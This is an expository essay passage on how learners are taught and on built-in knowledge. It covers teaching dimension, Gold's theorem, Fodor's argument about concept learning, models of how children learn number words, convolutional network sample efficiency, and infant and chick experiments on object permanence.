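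Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, showed that two examples are enough for any conjunction if the learner assumes that the teacher is trying to help. The two air parcels share only three features, and a helpful teacher would have varied any that did not matter, so the trainee can infer that all three do. This assumption is a case of Mitchell's bias from knowing where the examples come from. It can mislead the trainee if the examples were chosen at random, because two random air parcels would agree by chance on about half of the seven irrelevant features, and the trainee would wrongly take those to matter.

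Some rules are easy to state but hard to teach by example. Goldman and Kearns describe a class of rules in which one rule accepts everything and each of the others accepts everything except one item. To teach that all parcels go by air, the teacher would have to show all 1,024 kinds, because any kind left out might be the exception. About 100 random examples would satisfy the PAC standard because it allows some error, whereas the teaching dimension counts the examples needed to identify the rule exactly.

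Instead of giving examples, the teacher could say that everything goes by air. Stating any of the 59,049 conjunctions takes about 16 bits, while five examples take 55 bits (ten features and an answer each). But the learner must already know the language and have an interpreter, the part of a system that turns a stated instruction into behavior. Language also can't shorten a rule without a pattern, which takes as many bits to state as the full list of answers.

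A teacher can also break a rule into parts. Suppes and Takahashi (1996), in *Hierarchical Learning of Boolean Functions*, note that an arbitrary yes/no rule on eight features takes all 256 cases to learn. Some such rules consist of seven smaller rules with two inputs each, arranged in three levels like a knockout tournament. Each smaller rule has only four cases, so the learner can master all seven in 28 trials, or in 12 if it learns the rules at each level together. The learner must know which inputs belong together, and the teacher must be able to give feedback on each part.

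### Learners that make mistakes in checking

These calculations assume that the learner can always tell whether a rule fits an example. People and language models sometimes get this wrong. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026), Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo study how to teach learners that make such mistakes.

A learner that discards every rule that seems not to fit an example can permanently lose the right one through a single mistake. If it has a 1% chance of misjudging the right rule on each example, it has about a 95% chance of keeping that rule after five examples, but only about a 24% chance after 140. A safer learner keeps every rule, counts how many examples each seems to fit, and chooses the one with the highest count. Telle and colleagues prove that extra examples can't hurt this learner if its error rate on each example is the same for all rules and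 below one half.

The teacher can help by choosing examples that are easy to check. In one calculation, two examples each distinguish the right rule from a wrong one, but the learner misjudges one example 20% of the time and the other 10%. The right rule scores higher than the wrong one 64% of the time with the harder example alone, 81% with the easier one alone and 89% with both.

Telle and colleagues tried this on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning set to the minimum. They measured how often it misjudged whether a number up to 1,000 was a multiple of 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17. They then gave it a number and asked which of the five divided it. It chose wrongly less than 10% of the time for numbers it rarely misjudged, but more than half the time for some others. Stronger models made almost no mistakes in this arithmetic, so the choice of number would matter little for them.

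### Learning a language from positive examples

A child learning a language mostly hears sentences that belong to it, and seldom hears a list of strings that don't. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can do with positive examples alone. He treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner hears them one at a time and guesses a grammar after each, and every sentence eventually appears. The learner succeeds if it reaches a correct grammar and keeps it from then on.

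Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Take the infinite language a, aa, aaa and so on. A speaker repeats "a" until the learner guesses that this is the only sentence, which it must eventually do because that could be the whole language. The speaker then adds "aa" and repeats both until the learner guesses the two-sentence language, then adds "aaa", and continues in this way. A learner that can identify every finite language will keep changing its guess forever and never settle on the infinite one. If a learner does settle on the infinite language, it will be wrong about some finite one, and no further sentence can correct it because its guess already allows them all.

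The theorem covers several standard families of grammar, including the context-free grammars used to describe programming languages. People often cite it to argue that grammar is innate, alongside the poverty of the stimulus (the claim that children hear too little to work out the grammar they acquire), but it proves less than this use suggests. Valiant's method for conjunctions needs only positive examples, because it always keeps the narrowest rule that fits. In 1980 Dana Angluin described infinite families of languages that a learner can identify from positive examples alone.

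Gold also requires the learner to succeed whatever order the sentences come in, even one chosen to confuse it. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can learn a broad family of grammars from positive examples if the sentences come at random from a grammar that assigns them probabilities. If a guessed grammar predicts that a sentence should be common and the sentence never appears, that counts against the guess. A language learner needs a restricted hypothesis space, an order of preference among grammars or some further information, but Gold's theorem does not show that any of these has to be specific to language.

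### How much an architecture can save

Engineers often build a bias into the architecture of a neural network. In a fully connected network, every input, such as a pixel, has its own weights. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position, which suits images because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears.

Zhiyuan Li, Yi Zhang and Sanjeev Arora proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) that building in convolutional structure can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. In their task, the input is a list of d random numbers, and the network must determine whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that does not grow with d. A fully connected network, trained by most of the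 usual methods from a standard random start, needs a number that grows at least as fast as d², so making the list ten times longer raises this minimum a hundredfold.

The fully connected network can represent the right function, but its training treats all directions in the input space alike, so it has no bias towards the actual task over rotated versions of it. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d−1)/2 adjustable angles, which suggests why about d² examples are needed to rule out the other versions. The convolutional architecture treats the original positions as special from the start. The proof concerns one artificial task, so it can't be used to calculate how many fewer photographs an engineer would need with a convolutional network.

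With real photographs, the stronger bias can become a disadvantage as the data grows. Goldblum and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with a larger vision transformer that has less built-in knowledge of images. GoogLeNet did better than the transformer on the small CIFAR datasets but worse on the much larger ImageNet. The researchers then combined the two networks, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, and the combination did well on both the small and large datasets. A designer can therefore build in a preference that enough data will override.

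### When more data stops helping

If a learner's bias rules out the right answer, no amount of data can correct that bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain this by dividing a learner's error into two parts. Estimation error is the difference between the error of the rule the learner picked and that of the best rule in its hypothesis space, and it tends to shrink as examples accumulate. Approximation error is the error of that best rule, and it stays the same however many examples the learner sees.

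Suppose parcels go by air if they are heavy or going abroad but not both, and the trainee considers only conjunctions. If all kinds of parcel are equally common, the best it can do is a rule such as "heavy and not going abroad", which gets a quarter of parcels wrong. More examples will not improve on that. The trainee will also keep making mistakes on the parcels it trained on, which is a warning sign that more examples won't help. If it got those right and only new parcels wrong, more examples might help.

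Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, compared how children and a convolutional network use extra labels. They taught made-up categories, such as "modi", to 24 children aged five to seven. Each category depended on an object's size, shape or surface pattern. For each one, the children saw six pairs of objects, with labels on one, three or all six pairs, and then picked out members from 12 new objects. The network trained on the same kinds of pairs. In the harder versions, irrelevant features made the defining feature less obvious.

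In the harder shape task, the network scored 60% with one labeled pair, 53% with three and 60% with six, so the extra labels did not help. The children scored 79%, 94% and 90%. In the size task, the network scored 100% even with one labeled pair, whereas the children scored 56%, 62% and 48%. The children seem to have had a bias towards shape, which helped them in the shape task and hurt them in the size task. The network learned size and pattern more easily than shape.

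The comparison was not quite even. For unlabeled pairs, the network still received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the children heard only "Look at these!" The children also had several years' experience of objects and their names, so their preference for shape may not have been innate. Six labeled pairs are too few to show that either learner had reached its limit. To find out whether the network's bias ruled out the shape categories or only made them slow to learn, an experimenter would have to keep adding labels and see whether the network's score eventually rose.

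## Choosing the first concepts and the ways to form new ones

The trainee in the parcel depot considered rules about weight, destination and fragility because the designer had given it those features. It could not have considered a rule about smell, because it had no feature for smell. Every hypothesis is made of primitives, so a designer has to decide which ones a learner starts with and how it can form new ones.

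A few primitives can be combined into many concepts. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes Jeffrey Siskind's model of word learning, whose primitives include CAUSE, GO and UP. (Capitals mark concepts, not words.) The model can define lifting as causing something to go up, and then use that definition in others. But the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that most concepts cannot be built this way, and later that even if a concept could be built, building it would not be learning it.

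### Fodor's argument

Fodor published the first version in 1975. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, record how he summarized it thirty years later:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about it and test that hypothesis against experience.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts it already has. Nothing else defines a primitive concept, so a correct hypothesis about one must contain the concept itself. Nobody can therefore learn a primitive concept.
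3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that most concepts are unlearned.

Suppose a teacher uses red and green blocks to teach a child the word "red". The child has to form the hypothesis that the word applies to red things, which requires already having the concept RED. The lesson teaches the child only which word goes with that concept.

This is plausible for RED, and Fodor pointed out that Hume had thought it obvious that primitive concepts are innate. Step 3 is the surprising one. Fodor based it on the fact that philosophers, linguists and psychologists had repeatedly failed to define ordinary words. Painting something can't just mean covering it with paint, because an explosion in a paint factory might cover bystanders with paint without painting them. If CARBURETOR is equally hard to define, it is unlearned too.

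By 2005 Fodor thought his argument did not need step 3. To learn that a bachelor is an unmarried man, a person must be able to think about being an unmarried man, and Fodor held that anyone who can think about that already has the concept BACHELOR. He concluded that nobody can learn even a definable concept. He added that unlearned concepts need not be innate. Experience might trigger them through some process other than learning, much as a gosling comes to follow the first moving thing it sees.

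Part of this is true of any learner whose design we know. Training a neural network only selects among functions that its weights could already produce. Rule and Piantadosi note that, similarly, no program written in Python lets Python express anything new. They also point out that Turing dealt with much the same puzzle in 1950, in his reply about machines with fixed rules.

### Learning without testing hypotheses

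The psychologist Susan Carey rejects step 1. Her counterexamples in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014) include memorizing a phone number and developing an aversion to a food. An animal that feels sick after eating something new may avoid it without comparing rival explanations. Carey also cites the indigo bunting, a bird that learns which way is north from the night sky. A bunting raised under the wrong stars in a planetarium can stay disoriented for life. Rule and Piantadosi reply that the bird may already have a concept of the north star and learn only where it is.

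At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler proposed that babies start with about 16 spatial primitives, such as paths, contact and containers, and redescribe what they see in these terms. In her account, babies class something as an animal if it starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. The concept DOG comes later, as a subdivision of ANIMAL. If Mandler is right, step 3 looks weaker too, because Fodor was trying to break down the wrong concepts.

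A learner might also coin new primitives. In *The origins of concepts*, Weiskopf (2008) argues that several mechanisms for doing this count as learning because there are rational grounds for using them. For example, someone who can think of a sandwich only as "the thing I had for lunch" might introduce a symbol for that kind of thing, and could keep using it for sandwiches even when lunch is pizza. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence likewise argue that there are many promising models of concept learning and that Fodor's biological alternative is unworkable.

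These replies refute step 1 as a claim about all learning. But several of the mechanisms are specialized, so a designer who relied on them would have to build in more. That need is compatible with the view of Laurence and Margolis, whose book *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024) rejects Fodor's conclusion about concepts like CARBURETOR but defends a form of concept nativism. They argue that many concepts, on subjects ranging from objects to other minds, are either innate or come from learning mechanisms specialized for those subjects. Their case rests on evidence, for example about infants and animals, and does not require concept learning to be impossible.

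### How children learn what number words mean

Carey (2004) uses the word bootstrapping for learning that creates concepts more powerful than the ones the learner had before. Her best-known example is number. Children can usually recite the number words up to "six" or higher before they know what the words mean. They learn the meaning of "one" first, then "two", then "three". A child who knows only "one" and "two" hands over one or two toys correctly but grabs a handful when asked for three. After about a year, at around three and a half, children suddenly understand all the number words they can recite.

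On Carey's account, a child first memorizes the list of number words as placeholders, without knowing what numbers they stand for. The child connects the first few words with mental models of small sets, then notices that each next word goes with a set that has one more object. The child learns what the remaining words mean by extending this pattern.

Lance Rips and colleagues objected that the account is circular. The first three number words fit ordinary counting, but they also fit a system that starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one. They argued that children who avoid that system must already have something equivalent to the natural numbers.

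Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, answered with a working model. Its hypotheses are short programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. It has 15 primitives, which the researchers describe as a partial version of core knowledge, though they need not be innate:

- three tests of whether a set has exactly one, two or three members
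- four operations on sets, such as picking out a member or removing some
- four logical operations (and, or, not, if)
- three operations on the memorized list, such as finding the next word
- one operation that lets a program call itself.

The correct program returns "one" if the set has one member. Otherwise it removes a member, runs itself on the rest, and returns the number word after the result. Given three ducks, it removes two, one at a time, returns "one" for the last duck, and then steps forward through "two" to "three".

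The model weighs how well each program fits the examples against how simple it is. The table shows the lengths of some candidate programs, not counting brackets or the opening that names the input.

| What the program does | Symbols |
|---|---:|
| Knows only "one" | 5 |
| Knows "one" and "two" | 9 |
| Knows "one", "two" and "three" | 13 |
| Counts correctly with the whole list | 10 |
| Counts to five, then starts again at "one" | 18 |

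The researchers simulated examples in which number words were about as common as in speech to young children, with a quarter of the words chosen at random. The model learned "one", then "two", then "three", and then the whole list at once. After 200 examples, its three most probable programs all gave the right word for every set of up to ten objects. When the examples came from a system that starts again after five, it learned that system instead. Its possible programs therefore included the alternatives that Rips and colleagues had in mind, and it favored ordinary counting because that program was shorter and fitted the examples better.

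The results still depended heavily on the choice of primitives. The researchers left out an operation for finding remainders because they had no independent reason to think young children have one, and they say that including it would substantially change the model's predictions. They also partly set the timing of the jump by hand. The full counting program is shorter than the one for the first three words, so without a penalty on programs that call themselves, the model jumped too early, soon after learning "one". In the main run, the penalty made such programs about 72 billion times less probable at the start. A wide range of penalties gave roughly the right order of stages, but the model cannot predict exactly when the jump should come.

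Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, object that the 2012 model begins with all the primitives it needs. In their own model, the learner notices that successive words match successive set sizes and then invents a new type of object, defined by the word list, to represent number. This helps explain why extra practice at counting small sets makes the jump happen earlier, even in children who already know those words. But their model searches only 75 candidate systems, including the correct one, so Fodor could raise the same objection to it. Any program that finds a concept could, in some sense, express that concept from the start.

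### Being able to express a concept and having it

The philosopher Georges Rey similarly objected to Carey that children possess number concepts all along and only come to "manifest" them, or become able to think with them. Carey answered that nobody disputes that, in this sense, everyone is born with every concept they will ever use. Carey seems right that the useful question is which concepts a learner can think with now.

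Even a complete wiring diagram may not show what a machine can express. In *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, Papert (1980) discusses the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. Its many detectors each check one tiny patch of a black-and-white picture and output yes or no. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Learning changes only the weights.

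Each detector in a perceptron covers only part of the picture, but the perceptron can learn to judge whether the picture contains fewer than, say, five blobs. On a grid, it can count the black squares, subtract the number of pairs of black squares that share a side, and add the number of two-by-two blocks that are entirely black. If the blobs have no holes, the total is the number of blobs. For example, one solid two-by-two blob gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. This method relies on a theorem that goes back to Euler, and someone who didn't know the theorem could study the wiring and find nothing that looked like number. Papert concluded that number is innate in the machine in some senses and not in others.

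Rule and Piantadosi propose to measure how far a learner has a concept, instead of asking whether it does. They take T, the number of bits needed to specify the concept, and subtract R, the number that the learner still has to get from outside. Their illustration is a set of word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. With only a keyboard, the user has to supply nearly all of it. If there is also an unlabeled button for each of the 19 chapters, the user has to supply only their order, which takes about 57 bits. With a button for each of the 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits, so the program already has 91% of the book. (The paper gives 36,316 bits and 94%, apparently because it used natural logarithms.)

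By this measure, a learner acquires a concept to the extent that it needs less outside information to use the concept next time. Limits on memory and time matter a great deal to anyone building a learner, though Fodor set them aside as theoretically uninteresting. A mind that can combine only five symbols at once cannot form a six-symbol concept in one step, but it can name two groups of three symbols and then combine the names.

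### Why two primitives can be enough

Some languages are universal, meaning that they can express any computation. One of them, combinatory logic, has just two primitives, K and S:

K x y = x

S x y z = x z (y z)

K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, x, y and z. It applies x to z, applies y to z, and then applies the first result to the second. Combinations of S and K can compute anything a computer can. For instance, S K K returns whatever it receives, because S K K x becomes K x (K x), which is x.

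Neither primitive resembles an ordinary concept. Rule and Piantadosi use this to dispute step 3 of Fodor's argument. Even if no other concepts define DOG, it may consist of simpler computations, just as a text file consists of bits, not smaller files.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of universal language can matter. Suppose A and B are both universal. Someone can then write an interpreter for B in A, and putting that interpreter in front of any B program gives an A program that does the same thing. If K_A(x) is the length in bits of the shortest A program that produces x, and the interpreter takes c bits, then

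K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The constant c depends on the two languages but not on x. A similar bound holds in the other direction, with its own constant. So for any x, the shortest program in a language with two primitives is at most a fixed amount longer than the shortest program in a language with thousands.

Even with this theorem, the designer has to provide inputs and actions. S and K can process a picture, but the learner needs a camera or some other source of information about color before it can use them to recognize red things.

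### What a longer program costs

The constant c could be thousands of bits. That hardly matters for a program of a million bits, but it could make up most of a program for a simple concept. Extra length matters especially when the learner has to search for the program, because b possible symbols give b^L strings of length L. Ten symbols give a million strings of length 6, and a learner that tests a million strings a second can try them all in one second. If the same concept takes 12 symbols in another language with ten symbols, the search takes more than 11 days. At 18 symbols it takes about 32,000 years. A translation that adds d symbols multiplies the number of strings by b^d.

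More primitives make some programs shorter, but they also add choices at every position.

| Possible symbols | Program length | Strings of that length |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| 20 | 6 | 64,000,000 |
| 20 | 5 | 3,200,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 160,000 |

Doubling the number of available symbols shortens the search here only if it cuts the program from six symbols to four. If it cuts the program only to five, the search takes more than three times as long as before.

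It is often better to name useful combinations as learning goes on. Suppose a learner starts with 10 symbols and must find a 12-symbol program that contains the same four-symbol piece twice. If an earlier lesson requires only that piece, the learner can find it in at most 10,000 tries. Naming the piece gives the learner an 11th symbol to choose from but shortens the full program to six symbols. The learner then has about 1.8 million strings to try instead of a trillion.

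Practical learners don't try every string. The number model started from one program and changed it a piece at a time, for a million steps. Long programs were still hard to find. The model could express the 18-symbol system that starts again after five, but to find it, Piantadosi and colleagues had to steer the search towards certain kinds of programs that call themselves.

### Valiant's ways of adding concepts

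In Valiant's model, an educable system starts with a base set of attributes, such as those a person can recognize at birth. The simplest way to enlarge the set is for a teacher to name a new attribute. The system attaches the name to a new symbol, then either learns from labeled examples when the attribute applies or memorizes a rule for recognizing it.

Without a teacher, the system can join two existing attributes with "and". It might keep pairs that are surprising, such as snow in June, or pairs that occur more often than expected. If two attributes each appear in a tenth of all scenes and are unrelated, they should appear together in about one scene in a hundred. If they appear together in one scene in twenty, the pair may be worth naming. The system could also keep every pair it has seen at least three times. Valiant notes that this would let it learn more but require more computation.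 A thousand attributes make 499,500 pairs, and combining the attributes and pairs two at a time would give more than 100 billion.

The system can use a compound attribute like an original one, so adding compound attributes can let a learner with a narrow hypothesis space learn rules it otherwise could not. The parcel trainee who considered only conjunctions could not learn that parcels go by air if they are heavy or going abroad but not both. Suppose it gains two attributes, "heavy and going abroad" and "light and staying in the country". A parcel then goes by air if neither attribute applies, and that rule is a conjunction. By the bound for random examples, the number of examples that suffices rises only from 140 to about 160. If the trainee added all 180 possible pairs of conditions, the same calculation would give about 2,100 examples, or twice the number of kinds of parcel.

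Valiant also allows definitions that contain "there exists". For example, something might be an elephant if there exists a tusk that is part of it. A list of the animal's own properties cannot express this, because the definition involves a second object and a relation between the two. The system looks for that object only within the scene currently in its Mind's Eye, so it does not have to search everything it knows.

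### Few primitives or many

A small set of primitives is easy to specify and requires few assumptions from the designer, but even everyday concepts can need long definitions. A large set shortens the definitions of the concepts the designer expects, but it adds candidates to search and more ways to guess wrong about what the learner will need. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, observe that models of this kind typically assume their primitives in advance. A designer can instead treat the primitives as a guess and test them on a range of lessons.

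If the learner fails a lesson, the designer can try writing the correct definition in the learner's own primitives. If that is impossible, the learner is missing something, perhaps an input. If the definition can be written but is enormous, the primitives are probably too simple for the subject. If it is short and the learner can run it, the learner has the right pieces, and the problem is more likely to be in the search or the examples.

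Successful lessons can also reveal a bad choice of first concepts. If the same long fragment keeps appearing in the programs the learner finds, it should have a name. Primitives that never appear in them may only be slowing the search. If the learner masters a supposedly new concept almost at once, the designer may have built in the answer.

Some starting points make a concept harder to learn than having no relevant knowledge at all. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people may need more information to learn relativity than it takes to specify the theory, because they tend to think in terms of Newtonian space and time. Concepts learned later can cause the same problem. Das and colleagues describe children who treat fractions as a special kind of whole number and conclude that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. These children already have the primitives they need for adding, but they add the numerators and denominators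 separately, and will keep doing so until they understand a fraction as a single quantity.

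## Deciding whether knowledge of objects, space and people must be built in

The primitives in the model of counting were mostly operations, such as removing an object from a set. A learner may also need some knowledge of the world before its first lesson. Suppose a parent points at a cup, names it and puts it in a cupboard. The lesson works best if the child already sees the cup as a separate thing, expects it to stay in the cupboard and understands that the parent is pointing at something. People seldom teach this. Babies either start with it or learn it by themselves, and a machine's designer has to decide whether the machine could learn it by itself too.

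### Proposals for a starting stock

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that babies start with several separate systems of core knowledge, each dealing with one subject. Marcus quotes an email in which she lists at least six:

- objects and their motions
- agents, with their intentions and actions
- social beings and how they engage with one another
- approximate number
- distance and direction, for finding the way
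- shape, for recognizing living things and later artifacts.

Spelke doubts that there are many more, because a baby with more systems would need more information to work out which one to use.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, approached the question as a designer in *The Well-Designed Child* (2008). He argued that evolution has given children much of what they would otherwise have to learn, and that early plans for child machines did not take this into account. He asked what the world is like, and then which assumptions about it would help a child, such as that objects persist when nobody is looking at them and have more to them than their appearance. A robot child could start with these assumptions whether or not human babies do.

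Marcus put ten candidates to LeCun, drawn partly from Spelke's work. Five concern the world: objects, causality, continuity in space and time, what an object can be used for, and a mixed group that includes sets, places, paths and obstacles. Four are ways of handling information: structured representations, operations on variables, the distinction between a kind of thing and one example of it, and the weighing of costs and benefits. The last is translation invariance, which lets a system recognize something wherever it appears in an image. Marcus later thought he should have added time, and perhaps other people's intentions. LeCun rejected the whole list, but Marcus points out that LeCun's best-known work, on convolutional networks, builds in translation invariance.

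*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues, proposes that machines need "start-up software", chiefly an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's minds. It takes no position on whether this should be innate or learned. *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017), a reply by Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, agrees about the ingredients but argues that machines should learn as many of them as possible. It says physics and psychology are unusual because a programmer can copy a model from an existing science, while no comparable theory exists for Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

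Both sides discussed a collection of handwritten characters. Lake's earlier program could learn a new character from very little data, but its designers had built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes. A neural network by Danilo Rezende and colleagues produced plausible new versions of a character after seeing it once, and the same design also worked on faces. Lake and colleagues objected that this network needed extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues answered that the stroke program's designers had needed "pretraining" too, through their own past experience.

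That is a fair point about what it takes to build each system. But by the time someone teaches either learner a new character, it already has a good deal of built-in structure. The dispute is about where that structure should come from. Botvinick and colleagues were also willing to build in knowledge if it was generic enough. They cited a network with general assumptions about parts and causes, which could predict how objects would move even when there were more or fewer of them than in training.

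### Innate knowledge and necessary knowledge

Babies might be born with knowledge of objects even though a machine could learn it. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which could die if it had to learn about falling by trial and error. Evolution may have built in whatever was dangerous or slow to learn, so finding innate knowledge in an animal doesn't show that every learner needs it built in.

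Experiments on machines address necessity more directly, but success is stronger evidence than failure. If a learner without some component acquires the knowledge, the component was not necessary. If the learner fails, the component may still be unnecessary, because the learner may have had too little data, the wrong data or a poor learning rule. Even a success counts only if the experimenter did leave the component out and the test requires the knowledge.

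### Measuring what babies expect

Babies younger than eight or nine months don't search for hidden things, so the psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they haven't yet developed object permanence, the understanding that objects go on existing when hidden. But a baby might know where a toy is and still be unable to plan how to reach it. Psychologists therefore began measuring how long babies look at a scene, on the theory that babies look longer at something they did not expect.

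The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman. Each baby watched a screen that lay flat on a table, swung up and over like a drawbridge until it lay flat on the other side, and then swung back. The screen repeated this until the baby lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind it, where the rising screen would hide the box.

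The babies now saw two events. In the possible one, the screen stopped about two-thirds of the way over, where it would hit the box. In the impossible one, the experimenters secretly moved the box out of the way and the screen swung all the way over, apparently passing through the box. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, although the screen made the same movement that had already bored them. In a control experiment, with the box beside the screen instead of behind it, they looked no longer at the full swing than at the shorter one. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box still exists and that a screen cannot pass through it.

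Looking times don't show why a baby is looking. Susan Rivera and colleagues (1999) repeated the experiment without first boring the babies, and found that they looked longer at the full swing even when there was no box. They concluded that babies simply prefer more movement. The original control experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, but a baby who is not yet bored may well prefer what is familiar, so the result depends on how thoroughly the babies were bored in the first phase. Even if five-month-olds do expect a box to block the swing, they could have learned this since birth.

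Infant studies also tend to be small. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden character with eyes as it tried to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the babies these two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the one that had helped.

ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, repeated this on a much larger scale. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025) report that 37 laboratories tested 1,018 babies and could use the results of 567. Of those who saw the climbing scene, 49.3% chose the helper. When the characters instead pushed a lifeless object, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from chance.

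The result shows how misleading a striking finding from 28 babies can be. It does not discredit looking times, because the babies in these studies chose by reaching. It also hardly weakens Spelke's account of agents, which covers their goals and actions but not cooperation. It is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to build a liking for helpful people into a machine on the grounds that babies have one.

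### Chicks that had never seen anything hidden

Nobody can raise a human baby without letting it see objects disappear behind other objects, but researchers can raise chicks this way, and chicks can walk soon after hatching. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues hatched eight chicks in darkness. Each chick spent its first four days in a chamber whose display walls showed a single moving object, with nothing ever blocking the view of it. Chicks become attached to the first moving thing they see, so they would later try to rejoin this object.

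In the test, two screens rose from the floor of the virtual room and the object moved behind one of them. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it away, so a chick had to work out the object's position from the screen's movement. Seven of the eight succeeded. Each chick did more than 700 trials, which partly makes up for the small number of chicks.

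The researchers then raised four more chicks in a world where object permanence was false. Whenever the object went behind one screen, it came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times. All four still searched behind the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised with normal events.

This is strong evidence that chicks do not learn object permanence by watching things disappear and come back. It also shows a drawback of a strong inductive bias, since the chicks failed to learn a simple rule for where to look. But they do need some experience, as earlier work found that chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps about do worse at object permanence. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognized objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

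The chicks may have learned what they know about objects before hatching. Before birth, waves of activity sweep across an animal's retina, and each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path. Wood and colleagues suggest that a general learning rule could use these waves as its first training data. If so, the knowledge is built in by the time the chick hatches, even though general learning may have produced it inside the egg.

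### Networks with the view of a chick or a child

The same laboratory has tested whether neural networks can learn from what a chick sees. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses an experiment in which 35 chicks spent a week with one rotating object, which they saw only from a 60-degree range of viewpoints. The chicks could then distinguish that object from an unfamiliar one, even at 11 viewpoints they had never seen.

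The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around it and trained networks on the images. Most of the networks were convolutional, and each extra layer gives such a network more built-in spatial structure. The table gives scores for telling the two objects apart, and guessing would score 50%.

| Convolutional network | Before learning | After learning |
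|---|---:|---:|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The largest network did fairly well with random weights, so architecture alone can do some of the work. But it gained little from learning, and the 10-layer network overtook it. (The 4-layer network learned by treating images seen within about 300 milliseconds of each other as similar, and the other two by treating altered copies of one image as similar.)

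Vision transformers start without the spatial assumptions of a convolutional network and even have to learn which parts of an image are next to each other. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) found that transformers trained on the chick's view did as well as the chicks or better, so convolution is not necessary for this task. The transformers still had a little built in, because their learning rule was based on the assumption that the camera's current view is probably much like its view a moment earlier. This is close to the continuity in space and time on Marcus's list.

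The networks also had help that the chicks did not. To get an answer from each network, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on top with labeled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoints. Pandey and colleagues therefore tried a test without labels, in which networks trained only on the familiar object had to reconstruct images. One convolutional network and three of four transformers reconstructed the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one.

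*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that untrained transformers group objects by color, but most of those trained on first-person video group new objects by shape. Training on a chick's single-object world had the same effect. When the researchers limited where the virtual camera could look or move, the preference for shape did not develop. A designer could therefore provide a body that moves around instead of a built-in concept of shape. But none of these studies tested the networks on object permanence, for which the evidence of innate knowledge in chicks is strongest.

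Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, tried something similar with about 200 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on its head for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 30 months. Their transformers had two generic biases, translation invariance and a tendency to build complex features from simpler ones, but no built-in concept of an object, a person or a place. They trained the transformers to represent different views of the same image similarly.

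They then tested the networks on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognizing places and marking which part of a picture an object occupies. They expressed each score as a percentage of the score of a similar network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. The network trained on the child's video averaged 70%, and an untrained network averaged 19%. Networks trained on two other children's videos averaged 67% and 65%.

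The result shows that general learning can acquire much of the ability to recognize kinds of things from a modest amount of a child's experience. However, the networks relied too much on backgrounds, and a companion network that completed half-hidden pictures had trouble with details such as a dog's legs. The missing 30% does not show that children need innate concepts, because 200 hours is only a few weeks of waking life. The child may also have helped the networks by where it pointed its head, since any built-in interest in faces or moving objects would have influenced what the camera recorded.

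*BabyVLM-V2* (2025) extends this approach by training a model from scratch on infants' video and the speech they heard. Its tests come from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of assessments for young children, and so more closely match what a child of that age can do.

### Learning physics from video

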